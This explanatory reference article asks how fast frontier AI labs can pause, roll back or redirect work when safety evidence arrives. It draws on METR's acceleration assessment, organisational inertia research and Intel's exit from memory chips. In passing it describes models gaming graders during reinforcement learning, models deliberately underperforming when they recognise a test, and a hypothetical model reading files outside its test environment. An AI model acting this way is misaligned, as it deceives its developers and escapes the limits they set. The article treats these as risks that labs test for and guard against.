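# Can frontier AI developers change course quickly when safety evidence demands it

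## What changing course means at a frontier AI lab

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are leading examples. These companies learn about the dangers of their products largely as they go, from tests before release, their own staff's use and incidents after release. A warning sign is an observation, test result or incident suggesting that a system or process is more dangerous than people had assumed. Changing course means altering what a developer releases, trains, uses internally, funds or permits because of safety evidence.

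Labs changed course several times in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused training and Anthropic delayed the start of its next model. How fast a lab can change course depends first on what it has to stop.

### How a lab makes a model, and where it can stop

Work on a large language model starts with pretraining. The model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Software feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so engineers can halt a run quickly and lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. The chips then stand idle unless other work is ready for them.

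Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models get much of their skill at long tasks this way, but they can also learn tricks that earn a high score without doing the task. Engineers can halt all of this training, or drop one family of tasks and continue with the rest, so a pause (a temporary stop to a named activity) can be quite narrow.

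Labs evaluate a model during training and test it more intensively before release. They check whether it behaves as its developers intend and measure what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse, external testing, and the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. After a bad result, someone still has to hold the model back. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, to decide in advance how they will respond to different results.

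Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often begins before public release. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, and outsiders see little of this work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could attribute its recent progress to a single jump, with no change in the underlying rate. Data on the unreleased models rule out that explanation. An administrator can switch off internal access in moments, but staff on every project that relied on the model then have to find another way to work.

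Developers tend to release models to the public in steps. Google DeepMind announced Gemini 4 Argon as "rolling out soon" on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and published a safety post on October 13 (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). As long as a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it, replace it with an earlier version or withdraw it. A company that publishes the weights can no longer do this, because anyone may keep a copy.

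### From shallow changes to deep ones

The possible changes differ in how much of the company they disturb. In rough order, from shallow to deep:

1. Rolling back a version. An earlier model goes back into service, customers notice a difference, and little else has to move.
2. Shelving a release. A finished or nearly finished model stays inside the company, which forgoes the revenue it had planned on.
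3. Halting a training run. Chips need other work and every later stage slips.
4. Stopping internal use. Staff lose a tool that their daily work has come to depend on.
5. Moving computing power and staff. Safety research gains resources that product teams had counted on, so somebody inside the company loses an argument.
6. Adopting a new safety framework. The rules change for all future models, including ones that nobody has designed yet.
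7. Changing the company's strategy. The developer alters what it sells, how fast it intends to advance, or whether it stays at the frontier at all.

Organisation theorists would call the changes at the top of this list peripheral and those at the bottom core. The order reflects a judgment about how deep each change goes, which does not determine how quickly it can be made. An engineer can halt a training run sooner than a company can replace a model that thousands of customers have built into their software.

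The seven also differ in how visible they are. Anyone can see when a lab withdraws a product, but a shift of computing power leaves no public trace. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, planned in 2026 to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. For now, outsiders have almost no way to check whether a lab has kept a promise to move resources.

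### Four intervals

To compare the speed of a rollback with that of a change in strategy, this reference uses the same four time intervals for both. These intervals are its own measure, and labs do not report them.

Recognition time runs from the first warning sign until someone with authority treats it as serious. Decision time runs from then until someone gives an order to act. Execution time runs from the order until the activity stops or changes, and restart time runs from the stop until the activity resumes.

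Suppose an engineer at an AI lab notices a model reading files outside its test environment during reinforcement learning, and reports it as an ordinary bug.

| Date | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The engineer files the bug | None |
| March 11 | The head of safety reads it and calls it serious | Recognition, 9 days |
| March 14 | The chief executive orders a halt to the run | Decision, 3 days |
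| March 15 | The last training job stops | Execution, 1 day |
| April 5 | Training resumes with new monitoring | Restart, 21 days |

The lab took thirteen days to stop after the warning sign appeared, and the halt itself took one of those days. A faster way to halt would have saved a few hours, while a better way for the engineer to reach the head of safety might have saved a week.

Real cases are harder to measure. People often identify the first warning sign only when they review the logs afterward, and a company has some reason to date it late. Some stops are partial, and an activity that never resumes has no restart time. A short restart time may mean that the lab fixed the problem quickly or that it resumed without fixing it.

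### Why speed matters now

A thirteen-day delay matters more when models are improving quickly, and AI may itself be speeding up that improvement, though experts have disagreed about how much. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' account of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration of capabilities, and others who see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

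The most detailed outside measurement since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

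A METR team equal to two and a half full-time people did the work between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and its unreleased models.

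The main published number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

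METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

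Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR's team did not fully agree among themselves.

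A rival explanation doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR by pointing out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did. METR's view leaves some room for this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 gains. But METR's reasons are redacted on whether those factors still matter, so outsiders have to take its 80% largely on trust.

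If METR is right, the researchers themselves have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Growth rates of a product add, so total growth is *c* + *a*, where *c* is the growth rate of compute and *a* is that of algorithms. For the total to double while *c* stays the same, *a* has to rise to 2*a* + *c*. That is 2.5 times its old value if compute contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 times if they contribute equally, which matches the range Cotra gives.

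Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed. Doubling or tripling output then takes four to nine times the labour. Because good ideas get harder to find over time, she puts the current multiple at perhaps ten, though she is very uncertain. Informal polls of Anthropic staff produced answers as high as twelve, but METR gave them little weight.

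Even a fraction of that would make stopping internal use a much bigger change than it was two years ago. The lab would lose AI help across its research, and the people investigating the warning sign would probably lose it too.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind credits AI with part of its progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. This is an executive's remark, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

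Anthropic's handling of its own numbers shows that a company can be slow to recognise a warning sign even when it is looking for one. Its safety framework sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

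In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1 filing, a document for prospective shareholders, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra, who quoted the filing, concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. The measured ratio was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether the company had crossed the threshold of two was a judgment that the data could not settle.

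### Fast enough compared with what

The number of days a lab takes to change course means little apart from how fast its models are improving. If they improve at twice the old rate, the thirteen days in the hypothetical case cover as much progress as twenty-six days used to, so a lab whose procedures haven't changed has in effect become slower.

A lab changes course fast enough if it can recognize a danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the danger grows from a first warning sign into irreversible damage. The time available depends on the activity. A model in public use or an internal agent with access to the company's systems can do damage on the first day. A pretraining run usually leaves more time, since most of the danger comes once people use the finished model.

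Nobody knows in advance how long a lab has to change course. In practice, one has to compare its response time with dated events, such as the arrival of the next model or the next incident of the same kind. One should judge restart time by whether the stop lasted long enough for someone to find out if the repair had worked.

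## Structural inertia theory and how it has been tested

Like AI labs, most organisations may not adapt in time when conditions around them change. Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Their best-known account is structural inertia theory, which Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) and *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Structural inertia is an organisation's tendency to change more slowly than its environment. Hannan and Freeman argued that this tendency comes from the same habits that help organisations survive, and that trying to overcome it puts their survival at risk.

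### Why reliable organisations resist change

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection explains much of the fit between organisations and their surroundings. Most theorists at the time attributed that fit to adaptation, in which managers notice that conditions have changed and adjust. AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* summarises their paper as arguing that organisations are largely inert, or that theorists can treat them as inert. For example, a city's restaurants may become more casual over twenty years because formal ones close and casual ones open, while few owners convert.

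Hannan and Freeman gave several reasons why managers struggle to adapt. A company has sunk money into equipment and training. Its leaders see only part of what is going on, and any reorganisation takes resources from somebody who will fight to keep them. People also come to regard existing arrangements as fair.

If inertia were simply a defect, competition ought to have weeded out inert organisations. The 1984 paper explains in four steps why it has not:

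1. Customers, investors and employees favour organisations that are reliable, meaning that they deliver much the same quality every time, and accountable, meaning that they can document how they used resources and why they made their decisions. Organisations that lack these qualities tend to fail.
2. To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to reproduce its structure from one day to the next, with the same roles, routines and lines of authority.
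3. Habits, standing rules and shared expectations make a structure reproducible, and they also make it hard to alter.
4. Selection therefore favours organisations with high inertia.

According to structural inertia theory, a company can't reduce its inertia without losing some reliability. A lab that overhauled its release process every week could respond quickly to a warning sign, but nobody could count on it to run the same safety checks from one week to the next.

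New organisations fail often, partly because their members are still learning their jobs and outsiders don't yet trust them. Sociologists call this the liability of newness. Hannan and Freeman argued that rebuilding an old organisation's core is dangerous because it brings this liability back.

### What counts as inert, and what counts as core

In structural inertia theory, an organisation has high inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than conditions change. A manufacturer that needs two years to replace its main product has high inertia if each generation of technology lasts one year, but not if it lasts twenty.

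The theory also applies mainly to an organisation's core, which Hannan and Freeman defined by four features: its stated mission, its form of authority and the terms between it and its members, its basic technology, and its broad marketing strategy. They ranked these roughly by how strongly internal and external pressures hold them in place, from mission down to marketing strategy, and treated everything else as peripheral. In their example, university lecturers change textbooks often and without opposition, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be a core change, because the curriculum determines which departments get money and shapes the university's identity. Intel's exit from memory chips in the mid-1980s was a core change by this definition.

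Three further predictions concern age, size and complexity. Inertia should increase with age, because routines settle as an organisation gets older. More complex organisations should take longer to reorganise, because more parts have to adjust to one another, and the longer reorganisation should make them more likely to fail.

The effect of size is harder to predict. Hannan and Freeman expected large organisations to be more inert, but a large organisation also has more reserves to survive a botched change. Haveman (1993), in *Organizational Size and Change*, predicted that large organisations will change less than small ones if size brings bureaucracy and insulation from political pressure, but more if it brings spare resources, decentralised structures and market power. The predictions for frontier labs conflict because the labs are young, rich in resources and increasingly complex.

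### The risk of failure after a change

Researchers have tested the theory mainly by checking whether organisations die more often after they change. They work with the hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given moment among organisations that have survived until then. A simple model of the hazard after a change is:

h(t) = h0(t) · exp(a − b·s)

Here h0(t) is the hazard the organisation would have faced at time t without the change, and s is the time since the change. The number a sets the size of the initial jump in risk, and b sets how fast it fades.

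Suppose a company faces a steady hazard of 4% a year, and a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 per year. These numbers are invented.

| Years since the change | Multiplier, exp(a − b·s) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 1.82 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 2.2% |

The added risk is gone when a − b·s reaches zero, at s = a/b, or three years. By then the company has had about an 18% chance of failing, compared with 11% if it had not changed. After year three its hazard is below the old level, which makes sense if the change was a good one, but its overall chance of survival doesn't catch up until a little over seven years after the change. The formula shouldn't be used much beyond that point, because it eventually predicts almost no risk of failure.

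In a 1995 review of this research, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll separated two effects that the formula combines. The process effect is the disruption caused by changing at all, and the content effect is the gain or loss from the new arrangement once it is in place. A company can choose an excellent new strategy and still fail while changing to it.

### Finnish newspapers

*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) modelled failure and change in 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years. The hazard of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined over time, as the formula describes.

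Their other main result, which was less expected, was that a newspaper that had just made a change also became more likely to make another of the same type. This effect faded too. A plausible explanation is that people in the organisation still remember how they made the last change and can reuse the procedure. Amburgey and colleagues concluded that the forces that make organisations inert also make them more malleable over time.

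An AI company that has withdrawn one model should find it easier to withdraw the next. But this momentum doesn't depend on whether the change was wise, so a company that has relaxed one safety rule may also find it easier to relax another.

### Silicon Valley start-ups

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) examined one way change might harm organizations, which is by causing people to leave. Failure counts reveal little about such mechanisms. They studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, typically about six years old. They asked founders what employment model they had in mind at the start, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind at the time of the study.

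The answers differed along three dimensions: what binds employees to the firm (love of the company, interesting work or money), how the firm controls their work, and how it selects them. Most answers fit one of a few coherent combinations, or a close variant. In the "star" model, a firm hires elite people for their long-term potential and gives them challenging work and considerable autonomy. In the "commitment" model, it hires people who fit the culture and relies on a family-like bond. In the "bureaucracy" model, it relies on formal procedures. The researchers measured change by counting how many of the three dimensions differed between the founder's model and the current chief executive's.

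Of 173 firms, 101 supplied usable figures on staff turnover, giving 327 observations between 1991 and 1995, most covering a full year. Average turnover was 13% a year. In the simplest regression, the square root of annual turnover equals 2.594 plus 0.660 for each dimension changed. That gives about 6.7% for a firm that changed nothing (2.594 squared) and 20.9% for a firm that changed all three (4.574 squared), a gap of 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues put the gap at 3.92 points, but they squared 3 × 0.660 without the constant, which understates the gap their equation implies. The coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.644, when they controlled for the firm's age, size, funding, industry and changes of chief executive.

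Differences like these add up. At 13% annual turnover, 57% of the people who started together are still there after four years, compared with fewer than 30% at 26% turnover.

The departures seem to have come mostly from long-serving employees. For each dimension changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points smaller, and the share hired in the past six months was about 5 points larger, even after allowing for recent turnover. Among the 54 firms with complete revenue data, those with higher turnover grew more slowly.

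Firms lost more people when they abandoned the star or commitment model, and moves towards bureaucracy were especially unsettling. This is a concern for AI labs, which hire elite researchers and often appeal to a shared mission. A new safety regime usually means more formal approvals, which some staff will dislike. Other staff joined because of the company's safety promises and may leave if it drops those promises. However, the evidence on particular transitions is thin, and the estimate for a move from star to bureaucracy comes from one firm.

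A broader problem is that the researchers didn't know when each firm had changed its employment model, so high turnover could have prompted the change rather than resulted from it. They argued against this on several grounds. A new chief executive was associated with higher turnover mainly when the employment model had also changed, and interviewees often described cultural change as divisive but never as a response to departures. These arguments are reasonable, but dates would be stronger evidence, and the researchers call their own findings suggestive.

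In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) re-examined the Silicon Valley firms' survival, stock market launches and valuations. They compared the effects of changing the employment model with those of replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the model did more harm during a firm's first decade. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate, though stock prices grew more slowly for a while. Employees seem to tolerate a new chief executive more easily than new terms of employment.

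### When change helps

The best-known contrary evidence comes from California's savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for home mortgages. High interest rates and deregulation undermined that business around 1980. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992), Heather Haveman found that associations could improve their financial performance and chances of survival by moving into new markets, particularly when the new business built on their existing skills.

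This shows how much depends on the baseline, h0, but doesn't refute the formula. When an environment collapses, h0 rises for every organization that doesn't change, so a disruptive change may still be safer. Building on existing skills presumably also keeps the disruption small. A lab that has already rehearsed a pause and has other work ready for its chips and staff would have a similar advantage.

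Results across the wider literature are mixed. Several studies from the 1980s and early 1990s found no increase in organizational deaths after change. Some supported the distinction between core and periphery, and others did not.

### How one change sets off others

Part of the trouble was that researchers disagreed about what belonged to an organization's core. By the early 2000s they had applied the label to a very wide range of features. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll abandoned the list of four core features, which Hannan had helped write, and proposed judging a change by how many other changes it forces.

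They describe an organisation as a set of units, such as departments, some of which set rules for others. When one unit changes its rules, the units below it may no longer comply. Those that don't comply must change what they do, which may put further units in breach. They call this sequence a cascade. One of their examples is General Motors, which adopted a decentralised structure in 1920 and then had to rework its product policy, financial policy and coordination methods to match.

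The size of a cascade depends on which units set rules for which others. Let p be the probability that a change in one unit puts a unit directly below it in breach. If a head office sets rules for two divisions that have no authority over each other, a change at head office causes 2p repairs on average. If one division also sets rules for the other, the change can also reach the lower division through the higher one, and the average rises to 2p + p². With p = 0.8 and ten working days per repair, this extra link raises the average total work from 16 days to about 22.

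For an organisation of any size, the expected number of repairs after a change in each unit is:

c = pR·1 + p²R²·1 + p³R³·1 + …

R is a table with a one wherever the row's unit constrains the column's unit and a zero everywhere else, and **1** is a column of ones. The first term counts direct effects, the next counts effects two steps away, and so on. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll call the average of c over all units the organisation's intricacy, I, and the typical time per repair its viscosity, v. If a change is equally likely to start in any unit, the expected total time spent reorganising is v × I.

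While people are busy with repairs, they miss opportunities, the organisation loses resources, and its risk of failure goes up. So the danger of a change increases with v × I. This result is derived from assumptions, not from observation. Some of those assumptions, such as a single p and a single v for the whole organisation, were adopted only for convenience.

The model is useful for thinking about how long a change takes to carry out, which can differ from the total work involved. Two divisions that don't depend on each other can make their repairs at the same time, but in a chain of units, each must wait for the one before it. Long chains of dependence are therefore the main concern for a manager who wants a quick halt.

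A change can also cause an unplanned breach of an old rule, because people forget rules that apply only in situations that haven't arisen for years. At an AI lab, such a rule might be a contract clause or an access permission that applies only when a model goes offline. Reversing the change may not help, because by then other units have already adjusted to it.

The cascade model also casts some doubt on the hazard formula. In the model, an organisation keeps losing resources while it reorganises, so its risk of failure should climb until the cascade ends, but most empirical studies find that the risk jumps and then declines. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll suggest that this pattern may come from the design of those studies, which record the initial change but not the later ones or the date when the reorganisation finished. The decay rate b may then mix companies that are recovering with companies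 that are still reorganising.

General Motors survived its reorganisation and came to dominate its industry. Alfred Sloan, who led the company, later wrote that its position would have been different if competitors such as Ford had not made large mistakes of their own. The authors take this to mean that rivals were having similar difficulties at the same time. By the same logic, a pause should put a lab at less of a disadvantage when its competitors are also pausing.

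### What a threat does to an organisation

Structural inertia theory covers carrying out a change more than noticing the need for one. Two other lines of research deal with how people in organisations react to bad news.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and whole organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They proposed that under threat, people typically take in less information, relying on fewer sources and on what they already believe, and control moves towards the top. Both effects push the organisation back to responses it knows well. That works if the threat is familiar, but if it is new, the organisation may repeat an old response more energetically when it needs a different one.

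For a lab, this could make a decision both faster and worse. A chief executive who takes personal charge can order a halt within hours, but may hear less from the engineers who understand the problem. And if leaders fear a competitor's next release more than a test result, threat rigidity will make them hold on to the release schedule.

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) examined newspaper companies as digital media arrived. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how people use it. A strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity by making managers willing to invest in the internet, but it made routine rigidity worse. Managers centralised authority, experimented less, and tended to run the new online business like a printed newspaper.

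If this carries over to AI, a large new safety budget may not mean that a lab has changed course, because the lab may spend the money through the same approval process and on the same timetable as before.

### Objections and replies

The main rival school holds that inertia theorists underrate managers. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen argued in 1997 that some firms have dynamic capabilities, meaning they can repeatedly rebuild their skills and resources as conditions change. According to the overview *Organizational Ecology*, inertia theorists associate superior performance with staying the same, while the dynamic capabilities school stresses the organisation's own choice of strategy.

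The two views are closer than they look, because a capability for change is itself a routine that a company has to practise to keep. The Finnish newspapers fit this reading, since one change made similar changes more likely for a time. A lab might become very good at rolling back models but remain poor at moving computing power between teams. A company's ability to change may also depend on who owns and governs it. *Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation* studies American savings and loans in the 1980s. It considers how governance affects a firm's handling of competency traps, in which it keeps refining what it already does well, and failure traps, in which it abandons each new attempt too early.

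Another objection is that a study that samples survivors misses the firms that changed and died, so it makes change look safer than it is. The Silicon Valley data have this weakness, because a firm had to exist in the mid-1990s for anyone to interview its chief executive. Studies that follow a whole population, as the newspaper study did, mostly avoid this problem. They still have a bias in the opposite direction, because companies in trouble are more likely to attempt a drastic change, and some of them would have failed anyway. Baron and colleagues checked for something similar in their turnover data by allowing for layoffs, financial turmoil and executive departures, and the effect of changing the employment model remained.

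The most serious problem with applying these studies here is that they don't examine safety changes. They follow companies that changed their markets, products or terms of employment, usually for commercial reasons, and measure failures, departures and revenue over years. A lab responding to a dangerous test result needs to act within days or weeks, and is unlikely to go bankrupt because it did. Safety changes may be harder than commercial ones because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, or easier because a halt requires people to stop doing something rather than learn a new business.

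The best reply is that the mechanisms of inertia don't depend on the motive for change. Teams that rely on a model have to adjust when the lab withdraws it, whether for safety or cost. Inertia can also improve safety, because a hurried executive will find it hard to skip release tests that are part of an established routine. But these are arguments by analogy, and the numbers from newspapers and start-ups can't be applied to AI labs.

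### Predictions for AI labs

The theory and its tests suggest five predictions specific enough for the cases to contradict:

1. Labs will make peripheral changes much faster than core ones. They should be able to withdraw or hold back a model version within days, but need months to redirect a large share of their computing power or alter their strategy. A core change that a lab completes in a few weeks and then keeps would count against the theory.
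2. Execution time will depend more on how many teams rely on an activity than on how hard it is to switch off. Stopping the internal use of a model should therefore take longer than stopping an isolated experiment, even if both require a single command.
3. After a scare, labs will move money and staff before they change their routines. It would be evidence against this if a lab rewrote its testing and release procedures first and left its budgets alone.
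4. A lab that has recently made one type of change will decide on the next of that type more quickly. If a lab takes longer over its second pause than its first, on similar evidence and soon afterwards, the prediction fails.
5. Changes to the terms on which people joined, including the company's safety commitments, will drive out long-serving staff in particular, and will do so more than a new chief executive would. The prediction fails if departures don't rise, or if most of those who leave are recent hires.

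## Intel's exit from memory chips, 1984 to 1986

Intel gave up its founding business in the mid-1980s and prospered afterwards, which would be surprising under structural inertia theory. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce started the company in 1968 to replace the magnetic memory in computers with silicon chips. Its main product became the DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the chip that holds a computer's working data. In 1971 an Intel engineer working on an order from a Japanese calculator company invented the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip. Intel's managers regarded it as a sideline for years.

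Intel left only the DRAM business and kept making EPROMs, memory chips that retain their contents when the power is off. EPROMs caused much of the financial trouble described below.

### How Intel lost the market it had created

Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from 82.9% in 1974 to 19.0% in 1976 and 1.3% in 1984, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. American start-ups such as Mostek caused much of the early fall. Japanese manufacturers then took over the market by making better chips more cheaply.

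*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) uses company papers and interviews to show how slowly Intel's leaders recognized Japan's manufacturing lead. The head of Intel's Tokyo sales office kept reporting that Japanese factories had higher yields, meaning that a larger share of their chips worked. "Nobody believed him, including me," recalled Eugene Flath, who ran component production. When Intel engineers began visiting Japanese plants in the autumn of 1983, they found yields of around 90%. Intel's own average was 50% by mid-1984, after years of work to raise it.

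### The rule that moved the factories

Intel's factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. In the early 1980s the company often had more orders than it could fill, so it had to ration wafers. *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation* (Christensen and Donovan, 2008) describes the monthly meeting where production schedulers did this, using a sales forecast for each product and the accountants' ranking of products by gross margin per wafer. The schedulers gave the top product all the capacity it needed, then moved down the list, and the last product got whatever remained.

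The margin on a wafer is the number of good chips times the price of each, minus the cost of making the wafer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory can process 1,000 wafers a month at $400 each. A DRAM wafer yields 200 good chips. A microprocessor wafer yields 50, which always sell for $20 each, so its margin is 50 × $20 − $400 = $600. Customers want 700 wafers' worth of DRAMs every month.

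| Year | DRAM price | Margin per DRAM wafer | Microprocessor orders, in wafers | Wafers for microprocessors | Wafers for DRAMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $800 | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $400 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $100 | 850 | 850 | 150 |

DRAMs drop from 70% of the factory's output to 15%, although the schedulers have followed the same rule every month and no executive has chosen to leave the business. The fall in price moves DRAMs to the bottom of the list, but they lose wafers because microprocessor orders grow. If those orders had stayed at 300, DRAMs would have kept their 700 wafers even at a margin of $100.

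By 1984 DRAMs made up 3% of Intel's volume, according to Christensen and Donovan, and 5% of its sales, according to Lécuyer. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who studied the company for twelve years and taught with its president, Andrew Grove, argued in *Fading Memories* (1994) that middle managers had in effect chosen to leave the market before top management did. He explained in an interview on The Innovation Show (*Robert Burgelman*, 2025) that Intel adopted the rule because it saw itself as a leading-edge company that ought to earn high margins, not because it wanted to change its strategy.

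Intel did not allocate research money by the same rule. Christensen and Donovan put the DRAM share of research and development at two-thirds while the factories were moving away from DRAMs; Burgelman remembered it as equal to the microprocessor share. On either figure, Intel was spending heavily to develop a product it had almost stopped making. Burgelman and Grove called this gap between stated strategy and actual behaviour "strategic dissonance". They dated it from 1981 to 1985, starting when revenue from microprocessors and related chips overtook revenue from memory.

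Intel's rule for allocating manufacturing capacity could not have completed the exit from DRAMs on its own. It left DRAMs whatever capacity other products did not use, and there was plenty after demand for those products collapsed in mid-1984. Managers still had to cancel DRAM research and tell customers that Intel was leaving the business.

It also needed favourable conditions. Burgelman noted that Intel could at first convert its factories from DRAMs to other chips fairly easily, and acknowledged that the company might just have been lucky. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a computer simulation of his theory, suggests how much the rule mattered. In one run, a company resembling Intel allocated its official budget purely by profitability. When the new business became more profitable, around the 48th month, money moved to it quickly and the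 company adapted. In another run, the company reserved 40% of the budget for its traditional business. The new business didn't get most of the money until after the 60th month, when earnings were already falling, and the company failed.

A profit rule wasn't enough even in the simulation, because the company still failed if it spent too much or too little of its spare resources on the new business early on. The model is a translation of Burgelman's theory, with settings chosen to resemble Intel, so its results show that his explanation is coherent but are not independent evidence for it.

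### Two accounts of the decision

Grove gave the best-known account of the decision in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, which Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* quotes at length. In mid-1985, after a year of argument, he asked Moore, then chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered, "He would get us out of memories." Grove asked why they shouldn't walk out the door, come back and do it themselves.

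Lécuyer dates the decisive step earlier, to November 1984, when Moore and Grove chose not to put Intel's newly engineered one-megabit DRAM into production. Intel announced about a year later that it would stop supplying DRAMs. Lécuyer writes that Intel ended all investment in DRAM technology in November 1984, but Grove remembered approving further research on unfinished products after his talk with Moore. Grove was writing a decade later and had reason to dramatize the story, but this admission is unflattering, so he probably didn't invent it. Perhaps Intel cancelled the one-megabit chip first and took much longer to accept that it was leaving the DRAM business.

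Intel's profit fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985, according to an article quoted in Granneman's *Intel's ups and downs*. In 1986 the company lost $173 million, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Sales fell 22% from 1984 to 1986. Intel shut eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 people, more than a fifth of its workforce.

Leaving DRAMs was only one cause of Intel's crisis. Lécuyer attributes much of the crisis to EPROMs, which had been Intel's most profitable line until Japanese firms cut prices by 90% in nine months. A weak market for personal computers added to the damage. By 1984, DRAMs were too small a part of the company for the exit alone to have eliminated a fifth of its jobs.

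### The four intervals at Intel

The danger here was to Intel itself and not to the public, but the same intervals apply.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1981: memory is no longer the larger source of revenue | November 1984: Moore and Grove cancel the next DRAM | 3 to 4 years |
| Decision | November 1984 | Mid-1985: they resolve to leave the business | About 7 months |
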